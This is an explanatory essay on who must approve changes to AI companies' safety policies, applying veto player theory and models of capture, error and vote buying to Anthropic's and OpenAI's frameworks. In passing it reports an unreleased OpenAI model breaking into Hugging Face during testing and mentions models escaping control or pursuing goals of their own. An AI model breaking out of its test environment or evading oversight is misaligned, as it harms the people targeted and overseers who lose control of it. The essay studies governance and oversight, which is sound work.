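# Requiring several bodies to agree before an AI company changes its safety policy

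## How AI companies change their safety policies today

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish safety policies that describe how they will assess and limit severe risks from those systems. The risks include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and systems that escape the control of the people running them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and other developers call theirs frontier safety frameworks. In most cases, the company that wrote the policy can rewrite it.

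Most safety policies require the company to test each new model and, if the model can do something dangerous enough, to add protections before going further. In its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, for example, OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development.

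Several groups have, or might have, a say in how an AI company is run. Managers, led by a chief executive officer (CEO), run the business from day to day. A board of directors appoints the CEO, can dismiss them, and makes the biggest decisions. Shareholders own the company and usually elect the board, so they can replace directors who cost them too much money. Trustees hold powers for the benefit of others or for a stated purpose. Anthropic has added trustees to the usual arrangement. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees safety decisions.

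A company may want to loosen its policy because protection takes money and time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, estimated that OpenAI's newest monitoring needs roughly 20% extra computing. A developer whose rivals don't carry that burden has a reason to prefer a less demanding rule. A company may also want to change a rule because it is badly designed. Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, required a round of model tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy revisions page that it finished one round three days late. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months, saying the shorter one led to rushed work. An outsider can read that as a sensible repair or as a company moving a deadline it had missed, and a rule about who must approve changes has to work in both cases.

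A rule for changing a safety policy can give a body one of three roles: consent, consultation or notice. If the rule requires the body's consent, the change cannot take effect until the body agrees. If it requires consultation, the company must ask for the body's view but may go ahead against it. If it requires only notice, the company need only tell the body. Political scientists call anyone whose consent is necessary a veto player. A body with a right only to consultation or notice is not a veto player, though it may be influential.

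### Who has to agree

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee responsible for carrying out the policy) propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT", the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log. The rule requires only the board's consent, although on a literal reading the board can approve only changes that the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer have proposed. Other employees have no role in the procedure.

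Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since September 2023, including five times in 2026. Some revisions tightened the policy. The July version also loosened one commitment slightly. Anthropic had promised to share completely unredacted risk reports with all staff who hold regular clearance, but now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. Other revisions, such as the repeated rewording of the threshold for AI that automates AI research, are hard to classify as tightening or loosening. Any body with a right of consent would have to consider many such changes, most of them routine.

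The trust has more power over some decisions that Anthropic makes under the policy than over the policy itself. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify them. Ordinarily, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and then send it to the board and the trust. But the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report if marginal risk analysis "plays a major role" in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis is Anthropic's term for the argument that its own models add relatively little danger, given the danger that other developers' models pose anyway.

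This requirement gives two bodies a real veto, and one of them is the trust, whose full consent is needed. Anthropic's policy does not explain why it singles out comparisons with rivals, but a likely reason is that a company can nearly always point to a rival that behaves worse, so the comparison could excuse almost any risk. The requirement's weak spot is that someone has to decide whether the comparison played a major role. Judgment calls about the policy's meaning belong to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two managers whose approval would otherwise be enough.

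OpenAI's rules are in two documents. When OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May, it said that the older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and that the new document explained how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Section 7 of the new document lists who may propose changes to it: the Safety Advisory Group (an internal group of OpenAI leaders), the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief officers for information security and compliance, the general counsel, and executive leadership. The legal department runs the process and determines which updates are needed. OpenAI then presents material updates to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and publishes them with its reasons within 30 days of the update.

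OpenAI names no approver in that passage, although its heading is "Update and approval process". Presenting an update to the committee for oversight is less than asking for its consent, and may not even count as consultation, because OpenAI does not promise to wait for the committee's answer. Under this text, OpenAI can make a change without hearing back from the committee, though the committee may have other ways to stop a change it dislikes. The *Preparedness Framework* divides the roles more clearly for decisions about safeguards: the Safety Advisory Group recommends, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects, and the committee oversees.

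The table compares the two companies' procedures, based on texts by Anthropic and OpenAI and on OpenAI's 2025 framework.

| Decision | Who proposes | Whose consent | Who advises | Who receives notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: change to the safety policy | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Trust | Public |
| Anthropic: ordinary risk report | Internal experts | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal reviewers, usually some outsiders | Board, trust, staff; public with redactions |
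| Anthropic: risk report that leans on comparison with rivals | Internal experts | Board and trust | As above | Staff; public with redactions |
| Anthropic: choice of external reviewers | Anthropic | Trust | Board | None specified |
| OpenAI: change to the Frontier Governance Framework | Safety Advisory Group, named officers, executive leadership | No approver named | Internal stakeholders, through the legal department | Board committee and Irish board (material updates, "for oversight"); public |
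| OpenAI: safeguards under the Preparedness Framework | Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI leadership | None specified | Board committee, which oversees |

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published their own safety policies in 2024 and 2025. Under the first versions, each company could change its policy without any outside party's approval. None of the five has a body like Anthropic's trust, so the choice between consulting such a body and requiring its consent is most concrete at Anthropic.

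Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy still seems to be in force in December 2026, but the company has continued to add measures alongside it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 19 October the company retired a completed goal from its roadmap, a separate list of public targets. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported a further step at the end of November: Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the company's recent actions as voluntary first steps "which we hope to formalize over time". That wording suggests that they are not yet part of the policy.

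OpenAI is further along in replacing its policy. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023. Constantin reported that two events prompted the rewrite. An unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing, and the company's forthcoming Astra model looked likely to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. The old framework stayed in use during the rewrite, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, applied it and concluded that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, described those practices, from sandboxes during research to incident handling.

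At both companies, practice changed before the written policy did, and in these cases it became more cautious. In August, OpenAI made its new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs without waiting for the policy rewrite. Requiring other bodies to consent to policy changes would not have delayed that step. It also would not stop a company from later dropping a measure that was never written into the policy.

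### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

The largest loosening so far took effect on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced Version 2.2 of its policy with Version 3.0. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had restated Anthropic's public commitment, dating from 2023, not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risks below acceptable levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the original policy defined levels of capability and the protections each required, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level.

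Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that unconditional promise. The policy now separates what Anthropic expects to achieve whatever its competitors do from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes in the current text that "we cannot commit to following" these recommendations unilaterally. It must still delay in two situations, both involving models able to automate AI research. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for its safety. Neither condition is met if one capable competitor is careless. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in either situation, but adds that it would strongly consider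 pausing in other cases too.

The revision was not all loosening. It brought in the risk reports, the public roadmap and a limited duty to seek outside review.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which one party's restraint achieves little unless the others also show restraint. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, those others would set the pace and the more careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen" but judged it likely enough to prepare for. A second reason was that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid.

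The timing of the revision gives some grounds for scepticism, because Anthropic loosened the policy when the old rules were about to require more of it. On 10 February, two weeks before the revision, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the policy's thresholds for automated AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic was already publishing similar reports voluntarily, so this requirement perhaps put only modest pressure on it.

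The obvious criticism is that Anthropic took back a promise others had relied on. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company published on the day of the release, predicted that some readers would be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". It answered that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. This is a fair account of the old text, but it also concedes the critics' most important point, which is that Anthropic's board could vote to withdraw the promise whenever it no longer wanted to keep it.

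The rule for amending the policy was already the same in substance, so the board made the decision in consultation with the trust. The change log covers the whole rewrite in two sentences and a link, and includes nothing about the trustees' advice. The current policy requires the trust's consent when Anthropic relies on its rivals' conduct to justify the risk of particular models. Oddly, Anthropic only had to consult the trust when it relied on its rivals' expected conduct to rewrite the policy itself, which was a far larger step.

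If the trustees had held a right of consent, they could have kept Version 2.2 in force by refusing the change. They could also have used the threat of refusal to bargain, for example for a text that kept the pause and added the new risk reports. But the managers who draft a proposal decide what goes into it, and trustees who could only accept or reject it would have had to turn down the reports to keep the pause. And if Anthropic was right about its rivals, a veto would have held the company to a rule that made the world less safe.

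All of this assumes that the trustees disagreed with the board, and there is little evidence that they did. Two months later, in Version 3.2, Anthropic gave the trust regular briefings, the right to request outside review of risk reports, and a veto over the choice of reviewers. The trustees may have pressed for a stronger check, or management may have offered one, but either way the change gave them no more say over the wording of the policy. The trustees also elect most of the directors, so they had another, slower way to resist the February revision if they strongly opposed it. The board's decision to go ahead is weak evidence that the trustees found the new text acceptable. Giving them a veto over the policy would probably not have saved the commitment to pause, though it might have made the commitment harder to drop.

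## How added vetoes make a policy harder to change

How much an extra veto matters depends on what its holder wants, what the other veto players want and where the policy already stands. The political scientist George Tsebelis built a theory from these elements in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) to compare very different governments, such as presidential systems with two legislative chambers and parliamentary systems run by coalitions. The theory can also describe a company's board, a trust and an outside evaluator.

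Each veto player has an ideal point, the policy it would choose if it could decide alone. It likes other policies less the further they are from that point, and a policy ten points too strict is as bad as one ten points too loose. A veto player therefore agrees to a change only if the new policy is closer to its ideal point than the existing one. If any veto player refuses, the existing policy stays in force unless the rules name another fallback.

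Tsebelis uses the term "winset" for the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the existing one. If the winset is empty, the policy can't change. If it is small, only a small change is possible, and the veto players may decide that it isn't worth negotiating. He uses the size of the winset to measure how easily a policy can change, and derives three results about it.

Adding a veto player never enlarges the winset (the set of policies that could replace the current one), because the new player can only rule out policies that the others would have accepted, and may rule out none. Moving one of two veto players further from the other, along the line that joins them, never enlarges it either. A less cohesive board, meaning one whose members agree less closely, can form different majorities for different proposals, so more proposals have a chance of passing than if the board were united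 and acted like one person. This effect appears only when a policy covers more than one issue. On a single scale, a body that votes by simple majority follows its median member, however far apart the others are.

Added vetoes are neither good nor bad in themselves. Whether people want a policy to be hard to change depends on whether they like it, as Tsebelis (2002) points out in *Veto Players*. A consent rule protects a weak safety policy as well as a strong one, unless it applies only to changes that loosen the policy.

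### A worked example

Safety policies can be placed on a scale from 0, the loosest possible, to 100, the strictest. In an invented example, the board's ideal point is 40, the trust's is 60 and an outside evaluator's is 75. The reasoning works for any other numbers.

Suppose the policy stands at 70. A board that could act alone would loosen it to 40. If the trust must agree, the board can get no lower than 50, because 50 is as far from the trust's ideal point as 70 is. The board proposes a policy just above 50, and the trust accepts because this is slightly closer to its ideal than 70. If the evaluator must also agree, the policy stays at 70, because the evaluator wants a slightly stricter policy and refuses any loosening, while the board and the trust refuse any tightening.

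A policy at 45 is also stuck, even though the trust and the evaluator both want it to be stricter. The board blocks any increase because 45 is already above its ideal point. The trust's veto doesn't prevent a stricter policy; without it, the board would have cut the policy to 40.

If the policy starts at 30, all three bodies want a stricter one, and the board will accept anything up to 50. If the board proposes the change, it picks 40 and the others agree. If the trust or the evaluator proposes it, the policy rises to 50. The table gives the result for these three starting points and for a policy at 80.

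| Existing policy | Board alone | Board and trust, board proposes | Board and trust, trust proposes | All three, board proposes | All three, evaluator proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| 45 | 40 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 70 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| 80 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 75 |

The gridlock interval, the range of policies that the veto players cannot agree to change, runs from 40 to 60 when the board and the trust must agree, and from 40 to 75 when the evaluator must agree too. A policy inside the interval stays where it is until someone's views change or someone new joins one of the bodies, and it may not move even then. Suppose the policy is at 50 and the board, under pressure from investors, shifts its ideal point from 40 to 20. The board acting alone would move the policy to 20, but the trust's veto keeps it at 50. This is probably the most useful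 thing a second veto can do for a safety policy, because commercial pressure on a board can change much faster than the reasons for the policy.

The table also shows how much the outcome depends on who makes the proposal. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, treats a proposal as a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so the proposer can pick whichever policy in the winset it likes best. If the policy starts at 80 and the board proposes a change that only the trust must approve, the policy falls to 40, the board's ideal point. The trust is 20 points from its own ideal point both before and after the change, so its veto keeps it from ending up worse off but doesn't improve its position. If the trust made the proposal instead, the policy would move to 60.

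Proposal power matters less as a policy becomes harder to change, because the proposer has fewer acceptable policies to choose from. If the policy starts at 80, the choice of proposer changes the outcome by 20 points when the board and the trust must agree, but by only 5 points when all three bodies must. The model assumes that the proposer knows what the others will accept. A proposer who guesses wrong gets nothing, as Charles de Gaulle found in 1969 when French voters rejected the reforms he had put to a referendum.

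If Anthropic gave its trust a right of consent but let only managers propose changes, the trust could slow efforts to loosen the policy but could not start an effort to tighten it. A policy at 30 would rise to 40, as it would if the board decided alone. To raise it to 50, the trust would need the right to propose its own text to the board.

Gridlock also gives power to whoever interprets the policy. Tsebelis makes this argument about courts, which can interpret a law as they like within the range where lawmakers cannot agree to overrule them. In the example, suppose the written policy stands at 70, all three bodies hold vetoes, and an official reads it as if it said 55. The evaluator would like to restore the original meaning, but the board and the trust both prefer the new reading and would block the correction. Any reading between 40 and 75 would also survive. At Anthropic, making the policy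 harder to amend would therefore give more power to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets it.

### How much each added veto contributes

*Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) explains that when views fall on a single scale, only the two most extreme veto players affect what can change. Any veto player between them is absorbed, meaning that it blocks nothing the others would not already block. One can therefore work out how much gridlock to expect from a given number of veto players without knowing their views.

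Suppose there are n veto players, and each one's ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the others want. The n ideal points cut the scale into n + 1 pieces. By symmetry the pieces have the same average length, 1/(n + 1). The gridlock interval runs from the lowest ideal point to the highest, so it contains all the pieces except the two at the ends, which leaves n − 1 of them. Its expected length is therefore

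(n − 1)/(n + 1).

This gives 0 for one veto player, 1/3 for two, 1/2 for three and 3/5 for four. If the existing policy is also equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, these are the chances that nobody can change it.

Each added veto contributes less than the last. The second adds 1/3, the third 1/6 and the fourth 1/10, and in general the nth adds 2/(n(n + 1)). A new veto player widens the interval only if its ideal point falls outside the range the others cover. This is certain for the second player, but the probability falls to 2/3 for the third and 1/2 for the fourth. Even a player outside the range has less room left to extend it.

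Real bodies don't get their views at random, so the formula is a baseline rather than a forecast. Who holds a new veto matters more than how many vetoes there are. Anthropic's trustees elect most of the directors, which should make the board's and the trust's views closer than two random draws. But if a company or government chose an outside evaluator for its caution, the new veto player would be near the strict end of the scale. A third veto of that kind could easily add more gridlock than the second did.

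### Several issues, voting rules and side deals

A safety policy covers many issues at once, which can make it much easier to change. Suppose the example has a second scale, for how much the company discloses to outside reviewers, and the board, the trust and the evaluator all want 50 on it. The existing policy is at 50 for strictness and 20 for disclosure. Strictness could not change on its own, because 50 is inside the gridlock interval. But the board can propose a package that cuts strictness to 40 and raises disclosure to 50. The trust's straight-line distance from the policy across both scales then falls from about 32 to 20, and the evaluator's falls from about 39 to 35. Both accept, and the board gets its ideal policy on both issues, even though two bodies that wanted more strictness each had a veto.

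Anthropic's February 2026 revision was broadly this kind of package, and trustees with a veto might have accepted it for the same reason. Requiring separate consent to each change would make bundling harder. In the example, the trust would agree to the extra disclosure and refuse the cut in strictness. But separate votes also rule out compromises that leave everyone better off.

With two issues, two veto players can block change completely only if the existing policy is on the straight line between their ideal points. Three veto players can block any change to a policy inside the triangle that their ideal points form. Tsebelis uses such a triangle to describe the United States, where the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president must normally all agree to a new law. A policy inside the triangle could never change if each chamber acted as a single player, but shifting majorities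 within the chambers allow small changes. He suggests that this is why President Clinton's ambitious health care plan failed while smaller reforms later passed.

How closely a voting body's members agree affects which policy changes it may accept. Tsebelis represents the body by a small circle, called the yolk, near the centre of its members' ideal points. Suppose the yolk has radius r and the existing policy is a distance d from its centre. A single person at the centre would accept only policies closer than d, but the voting body may accept some as far away as d + 2r. When members agree more closely, r tends to be smaller and the body behaves more like a single person.

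If the trust needs a supermajority to act, disagreement among its trustees makes change harder, whereas under simple majority voting it made change easier or had no effect. Suppose the trust has five trustees, with ideal points at 50, 55, 60, 70 and 80. Under simple majority voting, the median trustee, at 60, decides, and the policy falls from 70 to 50 as before. If four of the five must agree, the trustees at 70 and 80 can together block any loosening, and the policy stays at 70 even without an outside evaluator. The same rule can prevent tightening. If the policy starts at 60, four trustees would never agree to move it in either direction.

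A body can end up with a supermajority rule by accident. The European Parliament needs a majority of all its members, including those who are absent, to pass certain amendments. Tsebelis calculates that an amendment needs two thirds of those voting if a quarter of the members are absent, and all of those voting if half are absent. Empty seats on a trust would have the same effect if its rule required a majority of all seats instead of votes cast.

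The basic theory doesn't easily account for side deals. It assumes that a veto player considers only the policy in front of it, but in practice a veto player may accept a change it dislikes in return for something else, such as a promise that its view will prevail next time. Tsebelis deliberately leaves such trades out, though he doesn't deny that they happen. He argues that including them would make almost any outcome acceptable to somebody and leave nothing to analyse systematically. An Independent Institute review of his book treats the trades as the more natural starting point, on the grounds that a veto is a kind of property and its owner can exchange its value for favours.

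Trustees could trade a veto for things that help them do their job. If Anthropic's trust had held a veto over the policy in February 2026, it could have asked for the powers it gained in April in exchange for agreeing to the revision. Such a deal might have been good for safety, but the veto would not have preserved the old policy, even though the trustees preferred it. The gridlock interval is therefore best read as the range in which change is impossible unless somebody finds something to trade.

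### Tests of the theory

Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, tested his predictions on laws and government decrees about working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries from 1981 to 1991. In these countries the veto players are mostly the parties in the governing coalition. He expected a government to produce fewer significant laws if its parties were further apart on a left–right scale, and more if it lasted longer or differed more from its predecessor. The data, which included 75 significant laws, supported all of these predictions.

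The effect was modest. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, puts it at about one labour law fewer for the most divided government than for a single-party government. That difference is noticeable against an average of five significant laws per country over the whole period, but it depends heavily on four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of them were in office for a very long time, so they had more time to pass laws. Without the four, the relationship is no longer statistically significant.

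In his 2002 book, Tsebelis found that countries with many veto players passed fewer significant laws but more laws overall. If safety policies followed the same pattern, a company that added vetoes might revise its policy as often as before but make smaller changes each time. The number of revisions in its change log would then be a poor measure of whether the vetoes were working.

Angelova and her colleagues ran a much larger test, using about 5,600 reforms of social, labour, economic and tax policy in thirteen West European countries over roughly twenty years from the mid-1980s. They identified the reforms mainly by coding more than 1,000 country reports from the Economist Intelligence Unit. Taking all types of government together, they found no support for the theory. Governments reformed more when the economy was doing badly and when they stood further from their predecessors' policies,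 but the distance between the coalition's parties made no reliable difference.

They did find the predicted effect in minimal winning coalitions, in which every party's votes are needed for a majority and no outside votes are. Tsebelis's own test had shown the same pattern, with a significant result only for this type of government. In a larger coalition, the other parties can outvote one that objects. A minority government needs help from the opposition, so its own parties' agreement isn't enough. The theory seems to work best where each veto is real and the list of veto players is complete. A written rule that no change to a safety policy takes effect without the trust's consent would come close to giving the trust a real veto. It's less certain that the list of veto players would be complete, since a large investor or a government may be able to stop a change without being named in the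 rule.

There is also some evidence that it matters who proposes a change. In *Constraining Ministerial Power*, Becher (2009) combined the theory with the assumption that each minister controls proposals in their own field. He studied labour market reforms in industrial democracies from 1973 to 2000 and found that veto players limited how far ministers could move policy towards their own party's goals. Of these tests, this is the closest to the situation at an AI company, where managers draft the policy and other bodies respond.

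Ganghof's deeper objection is that nobody can observe a veto player's ideal point. Researchers have to infer it, often from the decisions they are trying to explain. They can then explain any agreement by saying that the body's ideal point was close to the proposer's, and any refusal by saying that it was far away, so the explanation can never fail. Left–right scores for political parties avoid this circularity, but they are a crude guide to what a party wants on a particular law. Ganghof doubts that the 1999 test could have refuted the theory, because researchers would have blamed a bad result on the scores.

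Ganghof also points out that people's views of a policy depend on what they believe it will do, and that events can change those beliefs for everyone at once. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand made large cuts of their own. He attributes these cuts to finance ministers changing their minds about the effects of high rates. The Australian cuts passed even though the Senate could have blocked them. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic in February 2026. If the trustees were persuaded that pausing alone would leave less careful developers in the lead, their preferred policy moved along with the board's, and a trustee veto would not have stopped the change.

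A veto player may also care about more than the policy. Opposition parties sometimes refuse a change that they mildly prefer, because voters would give the government the credit. Ganghof describes this with a "sacrifice ratio", the greatest distance from its ideal point at which a player will accept a new policy, divided by the existing policy's distance from that point. The basic theory sets the ratio at 1. The existing policy, at 70, is 10 points from the trustees' ideal point of 60, so with a ratio of 1 they would let the board lower it to 50. If they feared for their reputations and had a ratio of 0.6, they would accept a new policy no more than 6 points from their ideal point, and the board could lower it only to 54. An evaluator that wanted to keep its contract might have a ratio above 1 and accept a policy that it thought slightly worse than the existing one.

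These problems are worse for AI companies than for parliaments. Parties publish manifestos and vote in public, while Anthropic's change log leaves out even the advice that the trustees gave on the February revision. Trustees who never refused a change might share the board's views, have won concessions before the proposal was written, or be unwilling to use their power. Outsiders would need evidence of what the trustees wanted before learning what the board would propose, such as a published statement of the changes they would refuse, to know which explanation is right.

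## How added vetoes affect capture and mistaken approvals

The worked example assumed that each body judges a proposal correctly and acts for the interest it represents, but real bodies can fail at both. Capture happens when a body comes to serve the interest it exists to check, as a trust would if its members began to put the company's profits first. A body can also approve a bad revision by mistake. Adding a veto protects against some of these failures and makes others worse.

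Anyone who wants a harmful loosening of the policy approved has to capture every veto player, because a single honest one can refuse, but blocking a needed change requires capturing only one. Investors might want to block a tightening that would delay a profitable model, and a competitor might want to block a fix to the policy that would save the company money, such as Anthropic's move from testing every three months to every six months.

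Suppose three bodies must all agree to a change, and an interest has a 20% chance of capturing each of them, independently of the others. The figure is invented because nobody has measured such chances. The interest then captures all three with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, and at least one with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. With only one body, both probabilities would be 0.2. The two extra vetoes therefore make the interest 25 times less likely to be able to push through a looser safety policy, but more than twice as likely to be able to block a good change.

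At Anthropic, blocking is probably less of a danger than this suggests, because only managers propose changes. Investors who had won over the managers could stop a proposal to tighten the policy before it reached anyone with a veto. The extra vetoes would mainly help an interest without influence over management, such as the competitor.

### Capture with a common cause

The figure of 0.008 depends heavily on the assumption of independence. A government that badly wanted a model released might put pressure on the board, the trust and an outside evaluator all at once. Suppose half of each body's 20% comes from a common cause of this kind, which captures all three together. The common cause operates with probability 0.1. In the remaining 90% of cases each body succumbs separately with probability 1/9, which keeps its total at 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The chance that the interest captures all three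 is now

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101.

This is almost 13 times the earlier figure, although each body is as reliable as before. The table extends both calculations to other numbers of vetoes.

| Veto players | All captured, independent | At least one captured, independent | All captured, common cause | At least one captured, common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
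| 2 | 0.040 | 0.360 | 0.111 | 0.289 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.488 | 0.101 | 0.368 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.590 | 0.100 | 0.438 |

When capture can have a common cause, the second veto provides nearly all the protection against it that added vetoes can. The third lowers the chance of a captured loosening by one percentage point and the fourth by about a tenth of a point, while both also raise the chance of obstruction. If the common cause reaches every veto holder, no number of vetoes can bring the chance of a captured loosening below 0.1. Halving the probability of the common cause would cut that chance to about 0.05 for three bodies.

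One body's power to appoint another's members could be a common cause of failure in both. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) models an organisation run by two people, each of whom may be competent or incompetent. If the senior person chooses both successors, two competent successors and two incompetent successors are both more likely than if each person chooses their own. The paper concludes that a society that dislikes risk should prefer separate appointments when the average results are equal. This matters at Anthropic because the trust elects most of the directors, and the worst outcomes of a bad safety policy are far worse than the average ones.

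### Honest mistakes

Sah and Stiglitz mainly study people who all want the same thing but sometimes misjudge a project. Each reviewer reports only yes or no. In what they call a hierarchy, every reviewer must approve a project, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough and a project that one reviewer rejects goes to the next. A hierarchy approves fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but also rejects more good ones. Several bodies with vetoes over a safety policy form a hierarchy in this sense, even if none of them is senior to the others.

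Suppose each body approves 90% of good revisions and 20% of bad ones, and the bodies err independently. If three bodies must all approve a revision, 73% of good revisions (0.9³) and 0.8% of bad ones (0.2³) will pass.

| Rule | Good revisions passed | Bad revisions passed |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 90% | 20% |
| Two bodies must both agree | 81% | 4% |
| Three bodies must all agree | 73% | 0.8% |
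| Two of three must agree | 97% | 10% |
| Any one of three can approve | 99.9% | 49% |

A company that required agreement from any two of three bodies would approve fewer bad changes and reject fewer good ones than a company with a single body. But no body would have a veto, so this rule protects less against capture than requiring all three to agree. If the bodies are captured independently, as assumed earlier, an interest has a 0.104 probability of capturing at least two of them, 13 times its chance of capturing all three. Its chance of being able to block a good change is also 0.104, down from 0.488 when each body has a veto. A two-of-three rule therefore suits bodies that share an aim and differ only in judgement, while vetoes suit bodies whose aims might be corrupted.

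A common cause can lead several bodies to make the same mistake, just as it can lead to their capture. For example, management might give all three bodies the same misleading test results. If half of each body's mistakes have a common cause, three bodies with vetoes would together approve about 10% of bad revisions and 81% of good ones, compared with 0.8% and 73% if their mistakes were independent.

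Managers can resubmit a good revision that is rejected. If they resubmit each rejected proposal up to twice, and the three bodies judge it afresh each time, 98% of good revisions eventually pass and only 2.4% of bad ones do. Sah and Stiglitz show that organisations with a similar structure, in which any one of several chains of reviewers can approve a proposal, can accept more good proposals and fewer bad ones than a single reviewer, and that enough layers would eliminate error. Sah (1991) compares this to an engineering theorem about building a reliable system from unreliable parts, and points out that perfect reliability requires infinitely many parts, at infinite cost. Resubmission may work less well in practice. The same trustees reading the same proposal again are likely to repeat their first judgement, or to give in because they are tired of refusing.

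Three bodies need fewer reviews if they consider a revision one after another and stop at the first refusal. A good revision then takes 2.7 reviews on average and a bad one 1.2, whereas each takes three if all the bodies review everything at once. A later body can also learn from an earlier one's vote. Testa's *Bicameralism* describes a model in which a second legislative chamber treats a large majority in the first as a sign that a bill is sound, and rejects bills that passed narrowly. Similarly, a trust that approved a revision by three votes to two would give the next body more useful information by reporting the count than by reporting only the approval.

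### The price of consent

*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models the cost of winning over the people who must agree. One lobby offers legislators payments to pass a new law, and a rival lobby then has a last chance to break the coalition. The first lobby must make breaking the coalition too expensive for its rival.

Suppose a buyer wants a trust to change a safety policy, and a rival would pay up to $3 million to keep it as it is. The trust has five trustees, who vote by simple majority and have no view of their own. If the buyer pays three trustees, the rival needs to win back just one, so the buyer must pay each of them $3 million, or $9 million in total. If the buyer pays all five, the rival must win back three, so the buyer can pay each trustee $1 million, or $5 million in total. Buying more votes than necessary can therefore be cheaper, which is Groseclose and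 Snyder's main result.

Enlarging the trust barely changes the price of buying approval. With n trustees who have no view of their own, paying all of them costs 2n/(n + 1) times the rival's budget, which is always less than double. Requiring another body's consent raises the price much more. If three individuals each hold a veto, the rival needs only one refusal, so each holder must be paid the rival's full budget of $3 million, and each added holder raises the price by that amount. If each veto belongs to a five-member body that votes by majority, each body costs $5 million. Testa explains a result by Diermeier and Myerson about two-chamber parliaments in the same way, saying that a lobby must pay each chamber enough to stop it from blocking the law.

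Another model, with no rival lobby, leads to a similar conclusion. In *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, three voters decide by majority, and each may dislike a proposal by any amount between 0 and 1. A buyer who bribes two of them must pay each 1 to be certain of success, because each knows their vote will be decisive. If the buyer bribes all three, just over 8/27 each is enough, for a total of about 0.89, because no voter can be sure of being decisive. Chen and Zápal (2019), in *Sequential Vote Buying*, find the same contrast when a leader approaches legislators in turn and pays them up front. The first members are indispensable and get full compensation, while the later ones get almost nothing. When every body has a veto, each is indispensable, so none can be bought cheaply.

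In *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019), participants played the two lobbies, and seven legislators voted by a fixed rule. The participants bought larger majorities than they needed, as Groseclose and Snyder had predicted, but the model poorly predicted the exact number and size of the bribes. It did even worse when both lobbies made their offers at the same time. Critics have long objected to the model's assumption that lobbies take turns, since nothing obliges them to. The assumption is more reasonable for a consent rule, because defenders of the existing policy can respond after seeing the proposal.

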